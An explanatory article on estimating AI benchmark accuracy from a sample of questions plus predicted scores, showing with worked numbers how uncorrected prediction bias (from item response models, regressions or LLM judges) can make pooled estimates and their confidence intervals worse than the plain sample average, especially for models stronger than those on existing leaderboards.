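# Using Predicted Scores in Benchmark Estimates: When Uncorrected Predictions Are Worse Than None

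## What a benchmark score measures and where predicted scores come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and safety testers run an AI model on the set and report its average score. People use that average to compare models or to decide whether one is ready for release. A full run can be expensive, so evaluators often run the model on only some of the questions and estimate the full average from those.

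Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and an evaluator can pay to run 500. The evaluator draws 500 at random, and the AI model being tested gets 361 of them right, or 72.2%. The evaluator also has a predictor, a statistical model fitted to other AI models' results on the same benchmark, which gives a predicted score for each of the remaining 9,500 questions. The evaluator can ignore the predictor and report 72.2%, or pool the 500 real scores with the 9,500 predicted ones and report the average. Pooling covers every question without paying to run more, but 95% of the scores in the average are then predictions. If these are too high or too low on average, the pooled result can be further from the truth than the average of the 500 real scores.

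### Benchmark accuracy

Write N for the number of questions in the benchmark and S for the model's real score on a question, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Benchmark accuracy is the average of S over the whole set:

μ = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

An evaluator who runs all N questions knows μ exactly, apart from any variation in the model's answers between runs. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) set the problem up this way in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. They do not assume that the questions represent a larger population, because curated benchmarks often include adversarial and edge cases.

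People who quote a benchmark score sometimes have in mind generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish this from benchmark accuracy. Generalized accuracy stays uncertain even after a model has answered every question on the benchmark, because the benchmark could have contained other questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Predicted scores fill in missing results on a known list of questions, so they bear most directly on benchmark accuracy, μ.

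### Sampling error, bias and coverage

Let n be the number of sampled questions and f = n/N their share of the benchmark. Here n = 500 and f = 0.05. Suppose the model's true benchmark accuracy is 70%. A random sample of 500 questions will seldom contain exactly 350 that the model gets right. The evaluator above got 361, and another sample might give 341. The difference between the sample's accuracy and the true accuracy is sampling error, and it comes only from which questions were drawn.

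The variance of an estimate measures how widely it scatters around its own mean over many repeats of the evaluation. For the plain sample average it is very nearly

(1 − f) × μ(1 − μ) / n

which here is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 500, or 0.0004. The square root of the variance is the standard error: 0.02, or 2 percentage points. With 2,000 sampled questions it would be 0.9 points, and the factor 1 − f takes it to zero when n reaches N.

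Bias is the average error over the same repeats. The plain sample average has no bias, because the high draws balance the low ones. Mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2 points has a mean squared error of 4. An estimate with a standard error of half a point that averages 3 points too high has a mean squared error of 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. If its bias were 1 point, its mean squared error would be 1.25. So a biased estimate can be the right choice, provided we know the bias is small.

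A 95% confidence interval for the plain sample average extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. For the evaluator with 361 right answers, the interval is 68.4% to 76.0%, which contains the true 70%. A less lucky evaluator with 328 right answers would report 61.5% to 69.7%, which does not. Coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains μ, and it should be about 95% for a sound 95% interval. Bias can make coverage much lower. For the estimate that scatters by half a point but sits 3 points too high, an interval that reflected only the scatter would extend about 1 point on either side and would almost never contain the true value.

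A method's effective sample size is the number of questions plain sampling would need to get the same variance. For example, a method that runs 500 questions and has half the variance of plain sampling with 500 questions has an effective sample size of about 1,000.

### What a full run costs

Even question-and-answer benchmarks can be expensive at scale. Wu and colleagues cite $9,337 in fees for one evaluation on HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests from Stanford University. The original HELM study of 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Grading can add hundreds of hours of human annotators' time, or thousands of dollars if a strong language model does the grading instead, according to Truong, Tu and colleagues in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*.

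Agents work through a task in many steps, calling tools along the way, and each step needs at least one model call. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across 9 models and 9 benchmarks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) later compared the cost of each run on that leaderboard and found huge differences, driven by model prices and by the scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools and memory. The June 2026 prices that Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected for three frontier models in *EarlyEval* suggest that agents are still expensive to evaluate with newer models.

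| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM (2022) | one language model, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in API fees | Hugging Face |
| GAIA (web search and reasoning) | one agent, 165 tasks | median $140, maximum $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | one agent, 500 tasks | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | one agent, 517 tasks | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
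| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | one agent, 20 papers | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |

These prices are mostly for a single pass. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. A team tuning an agent also pays again after each change to the prompt or scaffold. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that accurate safety tests of models' security skills are also becoming too expensive to build.

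### Predictions from other models' results

Most predictors start from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per question. Public leaderboards supply many rows. For example, Wu and colleagues assembled right-or-wrong results for about 4,400 models on some 21,600 questions. The models with known scores are the source models, and the model under evaluation is the target model. P is the score that a predictor gives the target model on a question. It is usually a probability between 0 and 1, while S is either 0 or 1.

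The crudest predictor is a column average. If 80% of the source models solved a question, then P = 0.8 for any target model, strong or weak. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, takes the strength of the test-taker into account. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, for which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the formula

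P = σ(θ − d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. More complex versions add a discrimination value for each question, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

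This works better than one might expect from one number per model. Truong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions, and it reached an average AUC of 0.83 on held-out results. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher P to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC measures only the ordering of predictions, lowering them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged, but lowers the average prediction used in an accuracy estimate by that amount.

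A low-rank model allows for more than one kind of ability. It gives each model a short list of numbers u and each question a list v of the same length, then multiplies them pair by pair, adds up the products and applies σ:

P = σ(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …)

If each list has two numbers, the first might represent coding and the second factual recall, although the fitting procedure doesn't label them. Suppose the target model has u = (2.0, −0.5), so it is good at coding and poor at recall. For a question that draws mostly on coding, with v = (0.9, 0.4), the sum is 2.0 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6, and P = σ(1.6) = 0.83. For a question that draws mostly on recall, with v = (0.1, 1.2), the sum is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and P = 0.40. A single ability score could not produce a high prediction for this model on coding questions and a low one on recall questions of the same difficulty.

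The Rasch model is the special case where u = (θ, 1) and v = (1, −d), so the sum is θ − d. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats fitting item response models in general as completing a table of ones and zeros at a chosen rank, which is the length of the lists.

Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, fit such a model in stages:

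1. Choose u for every source model and v for every question so that the predictions match the known scores. The penalty for each entry is −log P if the answer was right and −log(1 − P) if it was wrong. A prediction of 0.83 therefore costs 0.18 when the model succeeds and 1.78 when it fails. A further penalty on large values discourages the fit from memorising the table.
2. Freeze the question lists v.
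3. Run the target model on some questions and find the u that best fits its real scores.
4. Compute P for each question that the target model has not answered.

Only u comes from the target model's own answers. The question lists come from the source models, and different questions may be hard for the target model. Tolochinsky and colleagues warn that the predicted scores are not ground truth and can be biased.

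Regression on source models can predict a full benchmark score without predicting the result on each question. Ndzomga predicts an agent's full score as a weighted sum of its results on a selected subset of tasks. The method, ridge regression, keeps the weights small, which matters when a benchmark has as few as 13 agents to learn from. The predicted scores were less accurate for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, but the predicted rankings remained largely accurate.

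Shi and colleagues use other agents' records differently. Their classifiers read the log of the target agent's run as it unfolds, stop the run once success or failure looks nearly certain, and record the predicted outcome as the score. On SWE-bench Verified, they stopped about 35% of runs, and 95% of their predictions were correct. Each agent's measured success rate moved by 1.1 points on average. The shift was small because wrong predictions affected under 2% of all tasks and the other 65% of runs had real outcomes. An evaluator who predicts 9,500 of 10,000 scores has real outcomes for only 500, so wrong predictions can shift the estimate much more.

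### Verdicts from an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a human or an answer key. It is used when the target model has already answered every question but trustworthy grades are scarce. Here S is the grade a human would give, P is the judge's verdict, and the n sampled questions are those a human has also graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, distinguishes judging that compares two models' answers from judging that marks each answer right or wrong; the second kind yields an accuracy. Evaluators routinely report the raw verdicts as if they were real scores, though Fiedler cites tests in which judges' own accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%.

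A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and the balance between these errors depends on the target model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time gets an average verdict of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is 10 points too high. At a true accuracy of 75% the errors cancel, and above that the average verdict is too low. The judge's prompt also affects the scores. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), worked examples skewed towards acceptance inflated accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points, while an equal skew towards rejection had no matching effect.

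When estimating μ, the error that matters is the average of P − S, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes as the judge's average verdict minus the true accuracy. A judge that wrongly accepts 10 answers in 100 and wrongly rejects another 10 gets the average exactly right, while one that makes only 6 errors, all of them wrong answers accepted, puts it 6 points too high. The same is true of predictions from other models' results, so a predictor's accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to how much it can distort the estimate.

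### tinyBenchmarks

Predicted scores became popular for this purpose after Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) published *tinyBenchmarks*, which used 100 questions from MMLU to estimate accuracy on the full multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They took the records of 395 models from a public leaderboard, fitted an item response model to three quarters of them and tested on the rest. They chose the 100 questions by grouping questions by their fitted values and keeping the most central one in each group.

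The average error of tinyBenchmarks was under 2 points, and in one test on 99 models the error stayed within about 4 points for all but one very weak model. A random sample of 100 questions would be off by nearly 4 points on average for a model with 65% accuracy, and matching tinyBenchmarks' average error would take roughly 400 random questions. Part of this gain comes from the choice of questions.

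One of their estimators, which they call p-IRT, is the naive pooled estimate:

f × (average of S on the sampled questions) + (1 − f) × (average of P on all the others)

With 100 questions out of 14,000, f is 0.7%, so the predictions carry more than 99% of the weight. The main result came from a version that blends p-IRT with a weighted average of the real scores and gives p-IRT less weight when the item response model did badly on held-out source models. Maia Polo and colleagues explained that p-IRT needed this because the bias can be large when the item response model is wrong, and a bigger sample does not eliminate it.

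## How wrong the uncorrected estimate is, with worked numbers

All of the error in the naive pooled estimate comes from its predictions, which *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) calls "stand-ins" for the true scores.

### The error formula

Write the estimate and the benchmark accuracy in the same form:

naive pooled estimate = (S summed over the n sampled questions + P summed over the other N − n) / N

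μ = (S summed over the n sampled questions + S summed over the other N − n) / N

Subtract the second line from the first and the sampled questions cancel. What remains is P − S summed over the N − n questions that the model has not answered, divided by N. The prediction bias b is the average of P − S over those same questions, so the sum equals (N − n) × b, and

error of the naive pooled estimate = (1 − f) × b

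This is arithmetic, so it holds for every evaluation, however the evaluator chose the questions or built the predictor. Suppose the evaluator samples 500 questions out of 10,000. If the predictions for the other 9,500 are 3 points too high on average, the estimate is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points too high, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% gets 72.85%.

Running more questions reduces the error in only two ways. It replaces predictions with real scores, which lowers 1 − f, and it gives the predictor more to learn from, which may lower b. The first effect is small. Doubling the number of questions run from 500 to 1,000 lowers the error from 2.85 points to 2.70 if b stays the same.

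The second effect can be large at first. Twenty answers from the target model give a rough idea of its ability, and 200 give a much better one. But the question traits, such as difficulty, are still estimated from the source models. Maia Polo and colleagues proved that p-IRT converges on the best available estimate as the sample grows if the true traits of every question are known. In practice an evaluator has only estimates of the traits, and the errors in those estimates stay in the predictions however precisely the target's ability is measured.

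Some learned methods barely improve with more questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared ways of shrinking TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The neural-network version of the SparseEval method was off by 9.2 points on average with 2% of the questions and by 9.5 points with 50%. Over the same range, the average error of a random sample fell from 8.3 points to 1.2. If a naive pooled estimate with a constant b started with an error of 9 points, that error would roughly halve by the 50% mark, because half of its scores would be real, but it would still be well above the random sample's.

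### Break-even with the plain sample average

The variance of the plain sample average, given earlier, is (1 − f)σ²/n, where σ² stands for μ(1 − μ), or 0.21 at 70% accuracy. To compare the two estimates, treat b as a fixed number. The naive estimate then has no variance, and its mean squared error is the square of (1 − f)b. It is worse than the plain average when

(1 − f)² b² > (1 − f) σ² / n

Dividing both sides by (1 − f)² gives the break-even condition:

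b² > σ² / (n(1 − f))

The table shows the numbers for N = 10,000, an accuracy of 70% and a bias of 3 points. The last column gives the share of random samples whose plain average is closer to the truth than the naive estimate.

| Sampled questions | Error of the naive estimate (points) | Standard error of the plain average (points) | Plain average is closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.97 | 4.6 | 49% |
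| 240 | 2.93 | 2.9 | 68% |
| 500 | 2.85 | 2.0 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 2.70 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 1.50 | 0.46 | 99.9% |
| 9,900 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 49% |

With 100 questions, the naive estimate has a clearly lower mean squared error than the plain average, but from about 240 questions its error is higher. The last column shows that even at 100 questions it is closer to the true score only about half the time. Its advantage in mean squared error comes from avoiding the plain average's occasional misses of 8 or 9 points, which that measure penalises heavily. Many studies report the average absolute error instead, and by that measure the naive estimate becomes worse than the plain average at about 150 questions.

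The order reverses again above roughly 9,760 questions. By then only a couple of hundred questions have not been run, and using slightly biased predictions for them is better than ignoring them. This second reversal matters little in practice, since both errors are under a tenth of a point. It happens because the quantity in the condition, n(1 − f), rises until half of the benchmark has been run, where it equals N/4, and then falls. If b is smaller than 2σ/√N, the naive estimate is never the less accurate of the two, whatever the sample size.

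For 10,000 questions at 70% accuracy, that limit is 0.92 points. It rises to 4.1 points for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 7.1 points for the 165 tasks of GAIA. A predictor can therefore be more biased on agent benchmarks than on large question sets before it exceeds the limit, although agent benchmarks also tend to have fewer past results to train it on.

The break-even sample size is very sensitive to the bias b because b is squared. In the 10,000-question example, the naive estimate is better up to 3,000 sampled questions if the bias is 1 point, but only up to about 560 if it is 2 points and 85 if it is 5. The break-even point also depends on the tested model's accuracy. If the model gets 95% of questions right, its scores vary much less, so a small random sample is already precise, and a 3-point bias makes the naive estimate worse from about 53 questions on.

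### A false confidence interval

When an evaluator pools 500 real scores with 9,500 predictions, the usual interval formula treats all 10,000 as measurements. With an average of 72.85%, the standard error is √(0.7285 × 0.2715 / 10,000), or 0.44 points, and the 95% interval is about ±0.9 points, from 72.0% to 73.7%. The true accuracy of 70% is 2 points below the lower end.

Drawing a different sample hardly helps. Each sample leaves a slightly different set of 9,500 questions to predict, so b varies a little, but it would have to fall from 3 points to about 0.9 for the interval to include the true value. The supposed 95% interval will therefore nearly always miss the true value. The interval from the 500 real scores alone is about ±3.9 points, more than four times as wide, but it does contain the true value 95% of the time.

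The ±0.9 would make little sense even if all 10,000 scores were real, because there would then be no sampling error. If the evaluator instead computes the spread from a column that contains probabilities, the interval is usually narrower than ±0.9, because values like 0.6 and 0.8 vary less than zeros and ones.

Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) constructed a similar case with an LLM judge in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*. In their synthetic data, humans would accept 73.3% of a system's answers, while the judge accepts 70%. An interval from 100 human grades runs from 65% to 82%, which contains the true rate but is too wide to be of much use. An interval from 740 judge verdicts would contain the true rate about half the time. With 5,000 verdicts the interval is only about ±1.3 points, and because the judge's bias is 3.3 points, it would contain the true rate in about one evaluation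 in a thousand. More verdicts make the coverage worse because the interval narrows around 70%.

### Plug-in bias

Statisticians call this problem plug-in bias. A plug-in estimate takes a formula that would be right if certain quantities were known and replaces those quantities with guesses. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for leaderboards that rank models by people's choices between two answers. The unknowns are the probabilities that people will prefer one model's answer to another's on a given prompt. A machine-learning classifier or an LLM judge estimates them, a function F turns them into ranking scores, and the leaderboard averages the scores over many prompts.

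Errors in the probabilities, whether from too little data or from a biased judge, pass through F into the final scores. Frauen and colleagues point out that these errors also undermine the confidence intervals. An ordinary interval reflects how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt, but does not account for an error that all the prompts share.

Benchmark accuracy is the simplest case because F leaves its input unchanged, so the estimate is the average of the scores and only their average error matters. Some ranking scores instead use log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can be biased even when the errors in p cancel. Suppose the true preference probability is 0.90 on each of two prompts, and the predictions are 0.85 and 0.95. The predictions average 0.90, but their average log-odds is 2.34, while the true value is 2.20.

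Better machine learning reduces plug-in bias but does not guarantee that it is small, because training generally minimises a predictor's errors on individual questions rather than making those errors cancel across questions.

### Predictions that lean towards past models

With few answers from the target model, a predictor has to rely on the source models' results. The column average from the previous section uses only those results. If the source models average 60% on the questions not run on the target, and the target's true accuracy there is 70%, b is −10 points. A better predictor also uses the target's own answers. If this closes 70% of the 10-point gap, its predictions average 67% and b is −3 points.

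This pull is partly deliberate. *Learning More from Less*, a 2026 method for small samples, describes each question by a single number, the share of source models that answered it correctly, and fits a regression from that number to the target model's real scores. Using each source model's result separately would be more flexible, but with so few real scores the estimates would be erratic. As a result, any two questions with the same share get the same prediction. If half of the source models solved a coding problem and half solved a history question, a model that is strong at coding and weak in history gets the same P for both.

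Many item response models estimate ability by combining the answers with an assumed distribution of ability, often a bell curve. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026), which draws on 504 item-response data sets, notes that this shrinks ability scores towards the assumed distribution, and that the choice of distribution tends to matter most in the tails. An unusually strong benchmarked model is in the tail, so its score is likely to be especially sensitive to that choice.

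In one such model, the assumed abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target's answers to a couple of dozen questions give an estimated ability of 2, with a standard error of 0.5. Combining this estimate with the assumed distribution gives an ability of 2 / (1 + 0.5²) = 1.6. On a question of difficulty 1, the Rasch formula then predicts a 65% chance of success, compared with 73% for an ability of 2. With several hundred answers, the standard error falls to about 0.1 and the combined ability is 1.98, so this part of the bias nearly disappears as n grows.

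More answers from source models help less when the target model is stronger than all of them. If none of 50 source models solved a question, there is no way to tell from their records whether it was slightly or far too hard for them. A stronger model might solve most of the questions that were slightly too hard and none of the rest. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a related problem with a fixed test set that keeps only questions on which at least one reference model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. If the target model's ability is outside the range of the reference models, the set may contain too few questions near its limit to measure its ability well. The paper proposes generating new questions at the right level, but that doesn't help someone estimating a score on an existing benchmark.

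### Question traits that go out of date

A low-rank or item response predictor assumes that what made a question hard for the source models makes it equally hard for the target. New training methods can break this assumption. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, tested it using the results of 66 models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that contest organisers had already labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, held that estimate fixed, and checked whether models released after September 2024 did better on the hard problems than it implied.

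The newer models' extra gain of 0.40 on the log-odds scale raises their success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%. Hard problems make up a third of the benchmark, so a predictor that was 7 points too low on them and right on all the others would be about 2.3 points too low overall, close to the 3-point bias in the worked example.

The same work gives some reason for optimism about old question traits. In data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, newer models had seemed to gain mostly on harder tasks. Meng and colleagues found that a single Rasch model with rising ability reproduced most of this pattern. Only the smaller effect on hard problems remained, and they showed it on just one programming benchmark, so it may be absent or larger elsewhere. Maia Polo and colleagues expected trouble from models that fail simple questions while answering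 complicated ones. They recommended periodically refitting the question traits with results from newer models, which requires paying for full runs of those models.

### Questions chosen for their usefulness

Many methods select which questions to run, on the assumption that some are more informative than others. Bowyer and colleagues list several, including Anchor Points and MetaBench. Anchor Points groups questions that past models answered similarly and runs the most typical one in each group. MetaBench uses an item response model to find the questions that are most informative about ability. Bowyer and colleagues' own method, mRMR, selects questions whose results track the full benchmark score without duplicating one another.

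The formula (1 − f)b holds however the questions are chosen, but the choice affects b and makes it harder to detect. In the Rasch model, a question that the model has probability P of answering correctly gives P(1 − P) of information about ability. That is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.05 when P is 95%, so a method that maximises information will seldom pick easy questions. If the target model has an unusual weakness on easy questions, perhaps because it formats its answers badly, the selected questions may never reveal it. The predictions for all the easy questions will then be too high.

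Random sampling also has a less obvious benefit. When an evaluator fits a Rasch ability to the sampled questions by maximum likelihood, the best-fitting θ is the one at which

sum of σ(θ − d) = number of right answers

where the sum is over the sampled questions. The predictions therefore match the real scores on average for those questions. If the questions are a random sample, the predictions will also be nearly right on average for the rest, even if they are badly wrong about particular kinds of question. What remains in b is then mostly sampling error, which does shrink as n grows.

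In the LiveCodeBench case, the 2.3-point bias appears when the Rasch predictor is fitted only to easy and medium problems. A predictor fitted to a random sample of all the problems would estimate a somewhat higher ability. It would overestimate scores on easy and medium problems and underestimate them on hard ones, and the two errors would roughly cancel.

Few methods have this protection in full. A starting assumption about ability or a penalty on large values weakens it. The general low-rank model has it only if one entry in the list v is the same for every question, as in the Rasch model. When p-IRT estimates a model's ability from several benchmarks together, its predictions need not match the real scores on any one of them. Treating b as fixed is therefore too pessimistic for a simple predictor refitted to a random sample, but reasonable for many of the predictors that evaluators use.

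Choosing questions at random instead of carefully may make the estimate only slightly less accurate. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. A random sample combined with a simple regression was among the best methods for target models similar to the source models. They concluded that the choice of questions matters relatively little.

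### Judges with lopsided errors

An LLM judge's bias depends on the target model's accuracy, as the earlier example showed. With a for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and r for the share of right answers that it rejects, the expression for the average verdict in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* rearranges to

b = (1 − μ) × a − μ × r

which is zero only at an accuracy of a / (a + r). This can distort comparisons between models. A judge with a = 24% and r = 6% has a bias of +3 points for a model with 70% accuracy and −3 points for one with 90%. Its verdicts put the two models at 73% and 87%, so a real gap of 20 points looks like one of 14.

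Having the judge grade more answers does not reduce the bias, because each new verdict is subject to the same error rates. An evaluator also cannot safely measure a and r on one model and reuse them for another. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that judge models tend to favour models similar to themselves, so a and r may differ between target models.

### When pooling makes sense

Pooling is a reasonable choice when real scores are few and the bias is likely to be small. With 30 sampled questions, the plain average for a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of over 8 points, so a predictor that is only 3 points off is much better. Pooling might suit a developer who wants to score many training checkpoints and can tolerate an error of a few points in each, especially since a bias shared by every checkpoint does not affect the differences between them.

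A blend like the one in tinyBenchmarks can do better than either estimate alone. For real scores from a random sample, Maia Polo and colleagues derived this weight:

weight on real scores = b² / (σ²/n + b²)

With a bias of 3 points and σ² = 0.21, the blend gives the real scores a weight of 30% at n = 100, 68% at n = 500 and 81% at n = 1,000, and gives the predictions the rest. At n = 100, the typical error of the blend is 2.5 points, compared with about 3 for the naive estimate and 4.6 for the plain average of the real scores.

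The formula needs b, which is unknown for a model that has not been fully run. Maia Polo and colleagues instead used the average absolute error of the predicted scores on held-out source models. This works if the target model resembles the source models, but otherwise the weight can be badly wrong. Suppose the bias estimated from the source models is 1 point and the target's true bias is 3. At n = 500, the formula then gives the real scores a weight of only 19%, and the blend is typically off by about 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

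Experiments with p-IRT fit this account. With 50 sampled questions per model, Zhang and colleagues found that p-IRT had an average error of 3.5 points, against 4.8 for the plain average, when the target and source models were drawn from the same set. When every target model was stronger than the source models, p-IRT's error was 5.1 points, against 4.6 for the plain average. Tolochinsky and colleagues, who were searching for the best of many newer models, also found that pooling did worse than ignoring the predictions. The case for pooling is therefore strongest for a model similar to those already on the leaderboard, such as a new fine-tune of one of them, and weakest for a model that may be better than any before it.

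## Checking whether the predictions fit the model being tested

Researchers can test a predictor on models whose full scores they already know. They hide most of a model's scores, estimate its benchmark accuracy from the rest, and compare the estimate with its actual accuracy. The result depends heavily on which models they test it on. A method that does very well on models like those it learned from can be off by 10 points or more on stronger ones.

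### Similar and stronger target models

Zhang and colleagues tested their 11 methods on benchmarks with 277 to 50,000 questions, including MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and the image-recognition test ImageNet. For each benchmark, they had the full results of 83 to 448 models. They gave each method a target model's answers to only 50 questions. They ran every test 100 times and reported the average absolute error.

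The models were divided into source models and targets in two ways. In the random split, a random 75% of the models were source models and the other 25% were targets, so both groups had about the same mix of strong and weak models. In the stronger-model split, the models were ranked by accuracy on the benchmark, with the weakest 50% as source models and the top 30% as targets. Every target was therefore stronger than every source model, as a new frontier model is often stronger than earlier models.

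The table gives the average errors, in points, for the main set of tests with 50 questions and a second set with 200.

| Method | How it estimates the full score | Random split, n = 50 | Stronger targets, n = 50 | Random split, n = 200 | Stronger targets, n = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sample average | averages real scores on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| AIPW | corrected estimate from random questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
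| GP-IRT | the tinyBenchmarks blend of p-IRT and real scores | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| p-IRT | naive pooling with an item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | weighted average of real scores on typical questions | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Double-Optimize | learns the questions and the regression weights together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Random-Search-Learn | regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
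| Anchor Points, predictor | regression from typical questions to all the others | 3.6 | 13.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Random-Sampling-Learn | regression on one random subset | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| PCA | low-rank completion of the score table | 3.7 | 14.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Lasso | regression that keeps only n questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 14.6 |

On the random split with 50 questions, nearly every method beats the plain sample average, and a simple regression cuts the error from 4.8 points to 2.9. On stronger models, the same regression has an error of 13.6 points. Running four times as many questions only reduces that to 11.1, while the plain average's error falls from 4.6 to 2.0. An evaluator who chose a method by its results on the random split would pick one of the worst for a frontier model.

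AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is the only method that still beats the plain average on stronger targets. It uses the sampled questions to remove the predictions' average error. Its error was lower than the plain average's on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the gain was small, averaging about 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200. Zhang and colleagues concluded that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed".

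They also argued that even on familiar models, plain sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method. Their averages only partly support this. Plain sampling was off by 3.3 points with 100 questions, while regression was off by 2.9 with 50. With 200 questions, plain sampling was off by 2.1, about the same as the best methods with 100.

### Why some predictors fail so badly

Principal component analysis (PCA) fills in the target's missing scores from a low-rank model of the whole table. Averaging the completed row gives a naive pooled estimate, and p-IRT is also an estimate of this kind. With 50 questions, PCA is off by 14.9 points on stronger targets and p-IRT by 5.1, so the damage from pooling depends heavily on the predictor.

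One cause of the large errors is shrinkage, the pull towards past models described earlier. Suppose the source models average 40%, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 questions per model, much of the variation in sample scores is noise, so a regression on the sample score would keep only about 70% of a model's distance from the average. A frontier model with a sample score of 80% would get an estimate of 40 + 0.7 × 40 = 68%, which is 12 points too low if its true accuracy is 80%.

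Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, though. With 200 questions there is less noise, so the regression would keep about 90% of the distance and the error in this example would drop to around 4 points. The errors that Zhang and colleagues measured fell by much less.

A likely second cause is that the regression gives each question its own weight. If no source model answered a question correctly, its column in the training data is all zeros, and the regression gives it no weight. A stronger target may answer that question correctly, but the target's estimated score won't rise. PCA has a similar problem with questions the target hasn't answered, because it predicts a score near zero wherever every source model failed. Sampling more questions doesn't fix either problem.

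An item response model is less vulnerable because it estimates one or a few abilities from the target's own answers. If the target does well on the sampled questions, its estimated ability rises, and so do its predicted scores on questions that few source models solved. These predictions can still be wrong, but they aren't limited to the range of scores the source models achieved.

In a test on ImageNet by Zhang and colleagues, regression had less than half the plain average's error when the source models covered all levels of accuracy. When they used only source models below 80% accuracy, regression still did better than the plain average for targets within the source models' range, but its estimates got worse for targets above it.

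### A measure of similarity

Accuracy is only one way in which a target can differ from the source models. Two models can both score 70% and fail on different questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a target and a source model are right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

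A target with 80% accuracy and a source model with 60% accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of questions if they succeeded and failed independently. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.32. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. The paper averages the target's similarity over all the source models.

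A gap in accuracy between two models limits their similarity. The two models in the example can agree on at most 80% of questions, even if the stronger one solves every question the weaker one does, so their similarity can't exceed 0.55. So a model much stronger than the source models will tend to count as dissimilar, even if the same questions are hard for it.

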